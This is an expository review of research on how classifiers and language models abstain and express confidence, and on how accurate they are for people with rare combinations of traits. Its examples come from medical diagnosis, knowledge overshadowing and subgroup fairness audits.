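A classifier that abstains when its confidence is below a threshold will still get many unusual inputs wrong if its confidence doesn't fall enough on them. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets in which a trait usually goes with a particular answer. They grouped examples by the combination of correct answer and trait. In the chest X-ray dataset, for instance, most patients with pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) already have a chest drain or another device. Patients with the fluid but no device are the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

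For each dataset, the researchers raised the confidence threshold step by step and plotted accuracy against coverage, here the share of cases answered. Average accuracy always rose as coverage fell, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy often didn't benefit:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Accompanying trait | Accuracy in the worst group as the model answers fewer cases |
|---|---|---|---|
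| CelebA photos | Hair colour | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds photos | Water bird or land bird | Water or land background | Rises at times, falls at others |
| CheXpert X-rays | Fluid around the lung | Drain or other device | Rises at times, falls at others |
| Online comments | Whether a comment is toxic | Mention of Christianity | Rises at times, falls at others |
| Sentence pairs | Whether one sentence follows from the other | Negation words | Rises, but more slowly than in other groups |

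According to the Stanford AI Lab's account of the study, worst-group accuracy in the three mixed cases never rose by more than 10 points until the models were answering very few examples. On the sentence pairs, answering only half the examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. Abstaining therefore cut the error rate by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three quarters in the next-worst.

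The distribution of margins explains this. An answer's margin is the model's confidence in it, on a scale where a coin toss is 0, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. With a threshold of 1, the model answers correctly when the margin is above 1, answers incorrectly when it is below −1, and abstains in between. Raising the threshold removes answers from the middle and leaves the two tails, so the result depends on which tail is larger.

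In an invented example, the margins of 90% of patients follow a bell curve centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 1. The other 10% have a rare combination of traits, and their margins follow a curve of the same width centred on −0.5.

| Patients | Accuracy with no abstaining | Share answered at a threshold of 1 | Accuracy at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual combinations | 84% | 52% | 96% |
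| Rare combination | 31% | 38% | 18% |
| Everyone | 79% | 51% | 90% |

The hospital would see its overall accuracy rise from 79% to 90%, while accuracy for patients with the rare combination would fall from 31% to 18%. The model abstains more often for these patients than for others, but it mostly withholds the answers it is unsure of, and the confident answers it still gives for them are usually wrong. Jones and colleagues proved that for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, abstaining more raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below 50%.

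A group that starts above 50% accuracy can still fall further behind. To measure this, the researchers compared each classifier's right and wrong answers at a given threshold with the same numbers of right and wrong answers drawn at random, regardless of group. On the worst group, the real classifiers did substantially worse than this random baseline. They proved that this always happens when the worst group's margins follow the same kind of bell curve as everyone else's, shifted towards more errors.

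Abstaining worked much better on models that were already about equally accurate for every group. Jones and colleagues obtained such models with a training method that minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest average loss. The method needs a group label for every training example. If a group has only three training patients, a large network could also drive their loss to zero by memorising them, without learning anything that helps it classify a fourth.

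### Calibration within each group

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, replied that abstaining is safe for a group if a given confidence score corresponds to the same accuracy in every group. They train a model's features to meet a condition called sufficiency, which means that once the features are known, group membership gives no further information about the outcome. The model's confidence scores can then be calibrated within every group. They proved that, with calibrated scores, each group's accuracy on the cases the model answers rises as the confidence threshold rises. For example, if 60% of a group's answers at 60% confidence are right, and 90% of those at 90%, dropping the less confident answers raises the group's accuracy.

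One method pushes a model towards sufficiency by training a separate predictor for each group on shared features. It penalises the features whenever a group's own predictor does better than one chosen at random from all the groups. The penalty disappears when every group's predictor gives the same answers.

In one of their four tests, they made a combination of sex and income rare by deleting all but 50 of the records with it from a US census dataset, then trained a model to predict income. They measured precision, the share of positive predictions that were right. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the difference in precision between the sexes was 22 points for a standard model, 12 for the method that Jones and colleagues used and 2 for their own. But average accuracy fell from 93% to 89%. On the other three datasets, their method raised average accuracy and reduced the difference in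 precision compared with the standard model.

The reply doesn't fully answer the original problem. Lee and colleagues define groups by the accompanying trait alone, such as whether a patient has a device. No useful score can be calibrated within a group defined partly by the right answer, because the right answer is the same for everyone in it. Their guarantee therefore covers patients without a device as a whole, but doesn't separately protect those among them who have fluid around the lung. The method also needs group labels during training and enough people in each group to fit a separate predictor, so it has the same problem with small groups as multicalibration.

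*Selective Regression under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to predicting quantities, such as a fall in blood pressure. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still usually check the fairness of abstention only for coarse groups. Instead of abstaining, its method makes predictions for very small groups consistent with those for the broader groups they belong to. The pregnant patient would get a stable answer, but the advice could be generic if her three conditions interact.

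Abstaining can also disadvantage people. Uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out, so people in those groups may lose the help of a useful tool more often. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse for putting off people it would rather not serve.

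### Choosing a confidence score

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested abstention on three ready-made image-text models, including two versions of CLIP. They set one confidence threshold, intended to let the models answer 80% of images, and their main measure of confidence was the difference between a model's two highest class scores. On the Waterbirds photographs, the models answered images from the least-covered group 13 to 22 percentage points less often than images overall. With OpenAI's version of CLIP, the error rate in the worst group was still 28.1%, whereas it would have been 22.7% if abstention had ignored groups.

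Using the highest class score alone shrank the shortfall to between 4 and 6 points, and raised overall error by about 2 points. But on NICO++, a collection of 60 kinds of object in six settings, the same change raised error in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. For OpenAI's CLIP, adding random noise to the original score would have been at least as good a way to even out coverage. A hospital would therefore have to test a confidence score on its own groups of patients, because published tests can't establish that the score would treat its unusual patients fairly.

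### What a direct test would require

The studies that isolate the co-occurrence of traits, or compare it with the frequency of single concepts, measured accuracy but not confidence. Most studies of confidence and abstention used inputs that were unusual in general, new subtypes or a few known groups, and didn't hold the frequency of each trait fixed. So if a model is overconfident about an atypical patient, we can't tell whether the cause is the combination of traits or a single rare trait.

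The background experiments by Sahoo and colleagues come closest to separating the two. They placed the same bird on different backgrounds, so that only the combination changed, and found that the background affected the models' confidence. But they didn't count how often each combination occurred in the models' training data.

A direct test would compare a model's accuracy and confidence on pairs of traits that are equally common separately but differ in how often they occur together. It would also need some pairs whose combination changes the right answer, as with the two medicines, because recognising brooms and birds doesn't test whether a model can predict an interaction.

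If a classifier is right about 80% of the time, researchers would need about 1,000 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in overconfidence. They can easily generate that many images, but a hospital could reach that number only by pooling patients with many different rare combinations of traits.

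## Experiments on language models

A classifier can indicate that a patient is unusual only through lower scores, but a language model can explain this in words. Users can ask it how many people share a patient's traits, which traits should change the treatment, or how confident it is in its advice. Researchers have tested all of these abilities, but mostly in separate experiments and seldom on combinations they knew to be rare.

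### Estimating how many people match a description

In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) wanted to warn people who post personal details online that someone might identify them. They collected 220 texts, mostly Reddit posts but also some chatbot conversations, with an average of four personal details each. They then asked language models to estimate how many people in the world fit each description. The reference answers ranged from 1 to 56 million, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of five.

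OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, was right 59% of the time when it worked step by step. About a quarter of the errors the researchers examined came from treating linked traits as independent. For a text about someone on the autism spectrum with social anxiety, the model used the general rate of social anxiety, 10%, instead of the rate among autistic people, which the researchers put at 50%. For the pregnant patient with diabetes and atrial fibrillation, the same mistake gives 16 matching patients instead of 3, which is off by a factor of 5.3 and would narrowly fail this test.

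The researchers' own method, BRANCH, makes a model estimate one conditional share at a time:

matching people = people with trait 1 × share of them with trait 2 × share of those with trait 3

In BRANCH, the model orders the traits, decides which earlier traits affect each later one (a map called a Bayesian network), and turns each share into a question about statistics. At the invented hospital, 8,000 patients have diabetes, 11% of them (about 900) also have atrial fibrillation, and 0.33% of those are pregnant, which leaves about 3 patients. BRANCH raised o3-mini's success rate from 59% to 73% overall, and from 55% to 74% on texts with four or more details.

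The last share is hard to estimate because few people know how many patients with both diseases are pregnant. When a model's confidence in a statistic is low, BRANCH simplifies the question, for instance by ignoring a dependency. If it instead used the share of all patients who are pregnant, which is 4%, the estimate would rise from 3 to 36. The method could therefore do worst on people whose traits seldom occur together.

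The comparison may also make BRANCH look better than it is, because human annotators produced the reference answers with a similar chain of conditional shares. But when they tested their procedure on 100 groups of known size, their estimates were off by only 22% on average, which is small compared with a factor of five.

Zheng and colleagues ran BRANCH with OpenAI's GPT-4o five times on each Reddit post in their test set and averaged the estimates. When the five estimates were closer together than usual, the average was correct 86% of the time, compared with 49% when they were more scattered. If a model's estimates of how common someone is differ widely, they are probably unreliable, and a program can detect this without having the right answer.

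### Rare in the world or rare in the text

Even a perfect estimate of how many people share a combination of traits can miss how rarely it appears in a language model's training text. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) searched the public training text of OLMo, an open model, for various combinations. They found 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones, although many women work in the field. When they asked OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists, it correctly named Fei-Fei Li but also listed a journalist and two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

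The count of zero is suspect, because OLMo could hardly have named Fei-Fei Li without having read about her. The search must have missed some relevant text, so counting phrases can make a combination look rarer than it is.

Medical text is also distorted in the opposite direction, because doctors publish case reports about unusual patients. A combination that a few hundred people have may appear in a dozen papers, while nobody writes up an ordinary patient with back pain and hay fever. A model could correctly estimate that very few people are like the pregnant patient and still give good advice, if it had learned how her conditions affect one another. A low estimate would be a reason to check the advice, but Zheng and colleagues' experiments do not show how much worse a model's advice becomes as its estimate falls.

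### When one condition hides another

Zhang and colleagues call OLMo's mistake knowledge overshadowing. Suppose a prompt contains two conditions, A and B, and *y* is the model's continuation. A overshadows B if

p(*y* | A, B) ≈ p(*y* | A)

The model answers much as it would if B weren't in the prompt. If A is diabetes and B is pregnancy, the patient gets the advice for diabetics in general. Venn described a similar practice of widening a group by dropping traits, but the model's answer doesn't show which trait it has dropped.

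To find out when this happens, the researchers fine-tuned several small models, meaning that they trained them further, on invented facts. For example, they attached made-up future years to made-up events and then asked when an event would happen. They varied how many training examples had the popular condition for each example with the unpopular one. Their measure divides the rate at which a model gives the popular answer where it is wrong by the rate at which it gives it where it is right. If those rates are 57% and 95%, the relative error rate is 60%. The results for Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, were typical:

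| Question | 10 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When an event happened | 46% | 50% | 59% | 71% |
| Where it happened | 51% | 59% | 68% | 74% |
| A person's gender | 58% | 60% | 63% | 68% |
| Who is *not* something | 73% | 77% | 82% | 83% |

The unpopular facts were in the training data, so the models could have learned them. Even at a ratio of 10 to 1, the models often gave the popular answer instead of the right one.

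In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on statements made of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which kept out anything the models might already have learned. They report that the relative error rate R follows a logarithmic law:

R = α × log(P / P₀)

P is the number of popular statements per unpopular one, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to the error rate. The same kind of formula held for model size and for relative length, which is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that makes it different. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", that part is "singer", one word out of seven, so the relative length is 7. One model answered this prompt with "Kim Jong Un". Lines fitted to the random-token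 models predicted the error rates of fine-tuned models with an average relative error of 8%.

If the effect of length carries over to medical prompts, a model is more likely to miss the word "pregnant" in a three-page history of diabetes than in a one-line question. The 2025 paper has one example of the length effect in a large model. GPT-4o gave a 0% chance of finding the cat in Schrödinger's box alive when the researchers said briefly that someone had put a dead cat in it, but 50% when they surrounded the word "dead" with the usual details of the thought experiment.

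Zhang and colleagues attribute overshadowing to over-generalization. Learning a pattern that fits most training examples lowers the training error quickly, but a model that relies on the pattern will also apply it to the exceptions. As evidence, they reported in 2024 that stronger weight decay, a training setting that encourages models to generalize, increased the errors.

### Whether larger and newer models do the same

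Both papers conclude that larger models overshadow more, but the evidence is weaker than for popularity. In the 2024 tests on random tokens, the average error rate in one family of models was 77% with 160 million parameters and 82% with 2.8 billion, with little change among the sizes in between. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the smallest model had a slightly higher error rate than the largest. Two 7-billion-parameter models already had an error rate of 100% at that ratio, so the logarithmic law must stop holding at some point.

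In contrast, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a finding that accuracy on rare facts rises steadily with the logarithm of model size. Both results can be true, since a larger model may store more rare facts and still lose some of them in competition with popular ones. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 13 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3, which the 2025 paper tested on a single question, has 671 billion. The trend is therefore a poor basis for predicting how the leading models behave.

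Tests on more recent models mostly concern the popularity of single people or things. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions with well-known but wrong options. The more popular a model's chosen option was, the less likely it was to be right, with a correlation of −0.89 in the hardest setting. The bias was also associated with poorly calibrated confidence. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), the effect of popularity differed among GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout.

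*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separated false answers that follow a strong association from those that don't. In Llama-3-8B, the association-driven errors occurred mainly on popular subjects, as correct answers did, so a subject's popularity couldn't be used to tell these errors from correct answers.

None of these experiments isolates a rare combination of common traits. In the overshadowing tests, the unpopular condition seems to have been rare on its own as well as in combination with the shared wording. Researchers could test such combinations directly by inventing 20 traits, mentioning each in 1,000 training documents, and varying only how often particular pairs appear in the same document. Classifiers also need this kind of direct test.

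### Making the ignored condition count

If a model has learned the right answer but another condition hides it, a change in how it picks words may bring the answer out. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 remedy, CoDA, removes parts of the prompt one at a time and checks which removals leave the model's predictions nearly unchanged. It then scores each plausible next word by

score(*y*) = log p(*y* | full prompt) − log p(*y* | prompt without the ignored part)

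Suppose someone asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning, and the model gives Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, a probability of 40% and an African researcher 10%. Without the word "African", the probabilities are 50% and 1%. Adding the word multiplies Bengio's probability by 0.8 and the African researcher's by 10, so CoDA picks the African researcher.

CoDA raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on synthetic overshadowed facts from 21% to 47%. On questions where a supplied passage contradicts what the model has memorized, accuracy rose from 9% to 27%. These are large gains, but most answers were still wrong. CoDA also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. If a model has learned nothing about the three conditions together, CoDA can only amplify whatever differences the word "pregnant" happens to make.

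The first half of the method may be more useful to a hospital than the second. A program could submit the patient's question with and without her pregnancy and compare the advice. If the two answers match, either the pregnancy makes no difference to the treatment or the model has ignored it, and a doctor could usually tell which. Doing the same with pairs of conditions would take only three more questions. In the 2024 paper, a similar check predicted errors with an F1 score of up to 82%. (F1 combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of errors that get a warning.)

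### Patients with several conditions

In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can diagnose patients who have more than one condition. They built 1,600 artificial cases with one to four conditions each. Half came from a decision guide for sick children, and half from DDXPlus, a public collection of synthetic patients with coughs, sore throats or breathing difficulties. For example, they made a DDXPlus patient with two conditions by merging the findings of two compatible single-condition patients and adding one or two unrelated complaints.

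Six models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini-3.8-Flash, received a list of possible conditions and had to name exactly those the patient had. In one version they read the full record, and in the other they could ask a simulated patient up to 20 questions. For comparison, the researchers trained a logistic regression on about 80,000 other cases from the same generator. The table gives the share of DDXPlus patients for whom each model named exactly the right conditions.

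| Conditions | Logistic regression, full record | Best language model, full record | GPT-5.6, full record | GPT-5.6, asking questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 76.5% | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 91% | 23% | 10% | 6% |
| 3 | 79.5% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 79% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

Even one extra diagnosis counts as a failure, which is why GPT-5.6 often failed even on patients with a single condition. But this strict scoring explains only part of the decline. If a model that succeeds on 76.5% of single conditions did equally well on each of two, it would get both right for about 59% of patients, but the best model did so for only 23%. Telling the models how many conditions to look for didn't eliminate the difference.

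The regression's success shows that the records contain enough information to identify most sets. The regression is a less fair standard for judging the models' medical ability, because it had learned patterns in how the program wrote the cases. Comparing the models with doctors would be more informative.

In a further experiment, Kesmen and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on patients with two equally serious conditions and opened the consultation with symptoms of one of them. GPT-5.6 identified that condition about twice as often as the other. When the opening included symptoms common to both, it identified the other condition in 51% of patients instead of 37%, but it identified both in only 32%. Forcing the model to keep asking questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. In the most complicated patients, who had four conditions, it had identified an average of 1.9 after 20 questions.

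This looks like overshadowing, with the first condition in the role of A, but the experiment can't show that training frequencies cause it. Doctors make the same mistake, which they call anchoring. The program that generated the cases also favoured conditions that often occur together, rather than rare combinations. Conditions that seldom occur together may share fewer symptoms, so the first may offer even fewer clues to the second. The scores reflect which diagnoses a model gave, not how confident it was.

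### Conflicts between treatments

The pregnant patient's diagnoses are already in her record, so her doctor has to work out whether treatment for one condition harms her because of another. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, looked for such problems in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that also protect the kidneys. A language model translated each recommendation into a logical rule. A separate program then searched for pairs of rules that could apply to the same patient but give opposite advice.

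In 90.6% of the conflicts, the two rules covered partly overlapping groups of patients. For instance, one rule might recommend a drug for chronic kidney disease and another might warn against it for people with low blood pressure. Each rule is sensible for most of the patients it covers, and the contradiction appears only in someone with both conditions. Such a patient resembles Venn's consumptive Englishman, except that a program can identify the combination without any patient records.

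Language models did much worse when they had to find the conflicts by reading the recommendations. GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.30, compared with 0.86 for the logic program, and no model found more than 18% of the conflicts. However, Xie and Du built the test from their own program's output, which experts then corrected, so conflicts the program missed were unlikely to be included. Only 20 of the 226 pairs in the test were conflicts of the overlapping kind.

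A logic program is also limited to what the guidelines contain, so it would miss the two interacting blood pressure medicines unless a guideline warned against taking them together. A language model might infer the danger from pharmacology, but the poor scores on explicit contradictions are a reason not to rely on it.

### Whether stated confidence falls

The simplest way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask for it as a number, called its stated confidence. Some models also provide the probability of the words in their answer. Either measure can change in response to cues about a patient's identity. Most tests of models' confidence on medical questions in 2026 used questions that were hard or lacked information, which is a different problem from a patient having a rare combination of traits.

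*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Warning the models that the clinical details might be incomplete hardly changed their confidence. The researchers then replaced the right answer to each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which became the only acceptable choice.

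| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Stated confidence, original | Stated confidence, right answer removed | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with confidence of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 69% | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 86% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 87% | 37% | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 91% | 97% | 16% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 99% | 100% | 24% | 76% |

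GPT-5 seldom abstained, but its confidence fell by 12 points. A hospital that ignored any answer below 80% confidence would have discarded about three quarters of GPT-5's wrong answers and less than a third of GPT-4o's. So a model's abstention rate and its stated confidence can give different impressions of how safe it is.

The low rates of abstention are partly due to the wording. The description of the patient was complete, so a well-informed doctor would have wanted to answer "none of these", and "insufficient information" is an odd way to express that. The two smallest models' near-certainty is harder to excuse. Llama-3-8B's stated confidence didn't reflect its measurable doubt. It stated 97% confidence on average, while the probability of its chosen option averaged only 28%, close to the 25% that each of four options would get if the model had no preference.

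Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate on average. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to give better confidence scores for questions about medical images. For one of them, Google's MedGemma, calibration error on the hardest set of questions fell from 66 points to 18. But on that set, a randomly chosen right answer had only a 51% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, close to the 50% expected by chance. The model had learned to be less confident about hard questions in general, but could not tell which of its answers were wrong. On an easier set that resembled its training data, a right answer had a 93% chance of getting the higher score.

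The closest description of a model staying confident about an unusual patient is an anecdote from the researcher Maximin Lange. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Lange recalls seeing models make fluent recommendations for patients unlike any in their training, with the same numerical confidence as for a textbook case. Lange and colleagues developed instructions that raised one model's rate of asking a suitable clarifying question from under 8% to 97%. Such questions help when information is missing, but that isn't the problem in the pregnant patient's case.

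### When every answer agrees

Another way to measure confidence is to ask the same question several times. Counting identical answers doesn't work for free text, because "stop the tablets" and "discontinue the medication" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy solves this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, according to a separate language model. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, then

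semantic entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. An eight-to-two split between two meanings gives 0.72, and an even split gives 1. High entropy is a sign that the model is guessing.

Low entropy is less informative, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Wang and colleagues' medical system samples eight answers to each question, and when all eight are wrong in the same way, semantic entropy is zero. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Overshadowing could cause such agreement, since all eight answers would leave out the pregnancy if "diabetes" overshadowed it every time.

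Wang and colleagues check the reasons a model gives when all its sampled answers agree. They assume that the reasons will be compatible if the answer rests on real knowledge, but that each sample will contain a different invented justification if the answer rests on a shared misconception. When their system searched for contrary evidence and answered again, it changed 14% to 27% of wrong unanimous answers, depending on the test, and 3% to 6% of right ones. A changed answer is a useful warning, but at least 73% of the wrong answers stayed the same.

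For a patient with a rare combination of traits, such a search may find little. It would help most when someone has already written about the conflict, as with the guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, but the model has missed it. Asking several models, instead of sampling one model eight times, might expose more errors, unless the models learned the same misconception from similar training text.

### Strong results on difficult cases

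Some evidence suggests that AI diagnoses unusual patients better than doctors do. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports on MAI-DxO, a system in which several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, order tests and challenge one another. On very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it found the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with access to reference materials. On cases from emergency departments, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for the physicians.

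These results count against any claim that language models work well only for textbook patients. They also affect how patients should be warned. If a model is less reliable than usual for a patient but still more reliable than the available doctor, telling the patient to ignore the model would do harm.

The comparison with physicians has limits. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports the objection that the physicians were general practitioners and internists, whereas specialists or whole teams would normally handle such cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the tests were simulations and did not establish what would happen to real patients. A case can also be difficult because of one rare disease, which is a different challenge from several common conditions in the same person.

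The two benchmarks also differ in what counts as a correct answer, which is the expected diagnosis in Microsoft's and every condition the patient has in CLIMB. When Kesmen and colleagues gave credit for naming at least one true condition, the models did better as patients had more conditions, because there were more correct answers. In a study of 21 models described by Managed Healthcare Executive, the models were similarly much better at the final diagnosis than at keeping several possibilities open. MAI-DxO's panel might do better than a single model on CLIMB, since the panel's members are supposed to challenge the first idea.

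박 reports 304 journal cases, so the system got about 52 of them wrong. Whether a doctor could use it safely depends largely on whether its confidence was lower for those 52 than for the rest, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

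## Subgroup audits in medicine and education

Auditors can use subgroup evaluation to check how well a model works for people who share several traits, such as Hispanic women over 80. Researchers often call these audits intersectional, a term from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued that the discrimination Black women face is more than racism and sexism added together. Published audits mostly define groups by demographic traits rather than illnesses, but a hospital that audited combinations of illnesses would face the same difficulties.

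### Why small groups are hard to audit

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used hospital records of people with diabetes. Its model referred the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk of readmission to an extra-care programme. The table shows how quickly groups shrink in an audit sample of 5,000 patients. The last column is the standard error of a group's estimated referral rate if the true rate is 20%.

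| Group | Patients | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5,000 | 0.6 points |
| Women | 2,689 | 0.8 points |
| Women over 80 | 620 | 1.6 points |
| Hispanic women over 80 | 6 | 16 points |

Combining gender, age band and ethnicity gave 32 groups. Eight had fewer than ten patients, and nearly half had fewer than 25. Auditors often leave out groups this small or merge them into an "other" category, which can hide a problem that affects only one of them.

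Some measures need even more data. The false negative rate is the share of readmitted patients whom the model failed to refer, so it can't be calculated for a group in which nobody was readmitted. If one patient in ten is readmitted, there is a 53% chance that none of the six Hispanic women was.

Testing many groups can also produce false alarms. Suppose a model treats all 32 groups equally and the auditor tests each one at the usual 5% level. If the tests are independent, there is an 81% chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold would prevent most false alarms, but it would make a real problem in a small group harder to detect.

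Herlihy and colleagues' remedy works much like partial pooling. In simplified form, they estimate

group's rate = overall level + effects of gender, age and ethnicity + group's own term

They also include clinical averages for each group, such as the average number of earlier hospital visits. A penalty shrinks effects that the data support only weakly. Each group keeps its raw rate if there is no penalty, while a very large penalty gives every group the same estimate.

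To test the method, Herlihy and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 from 73,988 admissions and compared each estimate with the rate in the full data. The regression was much more accurate than raw rates for small groups. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true rate about as often as they should. *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) had earlier reported accurate estimates for small groups from a model of the risk scores themselves. When Herlihy and colleagues tested that method, its intervals were even narrower but missed the true rate too often.

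The regression has little data on the six Hispanic women over 80, so it bases their estimate mostly on other women, other patients over 80 and other Hispanic patients. If the referral model fails only for people with all three traits, the estimate will miss most of the failure.

Herlihy and colleagues detected no difference in false negative rates between groups. Because the intervals were so wide, they concluded that the sample was too small to show whether the model missed readmissions equally often in every group. A hospital whose audit reported only which groups had failed a test could easily mistake such a result for evidence that the rates were equal.

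### When a patient's identity changes the answer

When patients are scarce, auditors of language models can change one detail in a case and ask the same question again. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) did this with 2,364 questions about adult patients from US medical licensing exams. They added one sentence giving the patient's sexual orientation (heterosexual or homosexual), religious identity (Catholic, Muslim or atheist), or both. They intended the sentence to be clinically irrelevant, so a reliable model should do equally well with and without it.

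They tested nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in its non-reasoning mode. They asked each question ten times and calculated confidence from the semantic entropy of the answers. Confidence is 100% if all ten answers agree, 77% if nine agree, and 0% if the answers are spread evenly over the four options. The table shows accuracy for five of the models and how many percentage points it changed with each added description.

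| Model | Original accuracy | Homosexual | Catholic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 64.2% | −2.4 | −1.1 | −5.6 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | −7.2 | −1.9 | −5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.3% | −2.9 | −0.8 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | −3.1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −1.4 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

The joint description caused a larger drop than either trait alone in Bio-Medical-Llama, but a smaller drop than "homosexual" alone in OpenBioLLM. GPT-5.1 changed least, and its smallest drop came with the joint description.

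Confidence also fell in these five models when the patient was homosexual, but by less than accuracy did:

| Model | Change in accuracy | Original confidence | Change in confidence | Original Brier score | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | −2.4 | 74.5% | −1.8 | 0.21 | +14% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | −7.2 | 74.9% | −5.5 | 0.10 | +32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −2.9 | 85.9% | −2.6 | 0.08 | +29% |
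| GPT-4.1-mini | −3.1 | 91.5% | −0.1 | 0.12 | +11% |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.4 | 92.7% | −1.3 | 0.07 | +6% |

GPT-4.1-mini got about 72 more questions wrong with almost no change in confidence, so a hospital that referred uncertain cases to a doctor would have had little warning of the extra errors. In the other four models, the drop in confidence was at least 70% as large as the drop in accuracy, yet their Brier scores got worse. A drop in average confidence helps only if confidence falls on the questions the model gets wrong.

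Testoni and Calixto's phrase "calibration crisis" is too strong for GPT-5.1, whose calibration error only rose from 5.53 to 5.54 points. The Brier score rises when a model makes more mistakes as well as when its confidence is badly calibrated. The percentages in the last column look large partly because the original scores were low. For example, OpenBioLLM's 32% increase was from 0.10 to about 0.13.

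GPT-5.1 did worse on open-ended versions of the questions, where its accuracy was 69.3% and fell by 3.8 points when the patient was homosexual. In one case, it correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to liver cirrhosis. When the description also mentioned that the patient was homosexual, it attributed the kidney failure to HIV instead, though nothing else in the case suggested HIV, and its confidence stayed high. This looks like knowledge overshadowing, with one word causing the model to overlook the clinical evidence.

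Testoni and Calixto acknowledge that some of the added traits are statistically associated with particular conditions, so a doctor might reasonably adjust some probabilities a little. But the correct exam answers stayed the same. The study didn't count how often these traits appear together in training data, so it can't show whether rarity caused any of the errors. It does show that a model's confidence may not fall enough when a description makes its answers worse.

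### Telling an interaction from a sum

Testoni and Calixto report that two traits together often cause more harm than the sum of their separate harms. Their accuracy figures allow 27 comparisons, one for each pairing of nine models with three religious descriptions. In 15 of them, accuracy fell further when the description included both traits than when it included either alone. But in only eight did it fall further than the sum of the two separate changes.

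Adding the two changes isn't quite right either, because it counts the effect of inserting a sentence twice. Even "heterosexual" lowered accuracy in eight of the nine models. A better comparison is how much accuracy falls when "homosexual" replaces "heterosexual", with and without a religious description in the sentence. For Bio-Medical-Llama, the replacement lowered accuracy by 0.8 points without a religious description and by 3.5 points if the patient was Catholic. For OpenBioLLM, the corresponding drops were 4.6 and 2.6 points.

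Testoni and Calixto give the necessary figures for five models. All three religious descriptions increased the drop in score in the three smaller models and reduced it in the two with 70 billion parameters. Many of these differences are about one point, or 24 questions, so chance could explain some of them. But the choice of baseline clearly affects whether the traits seem to interact, and auditors have not agreed on which baseline to use.

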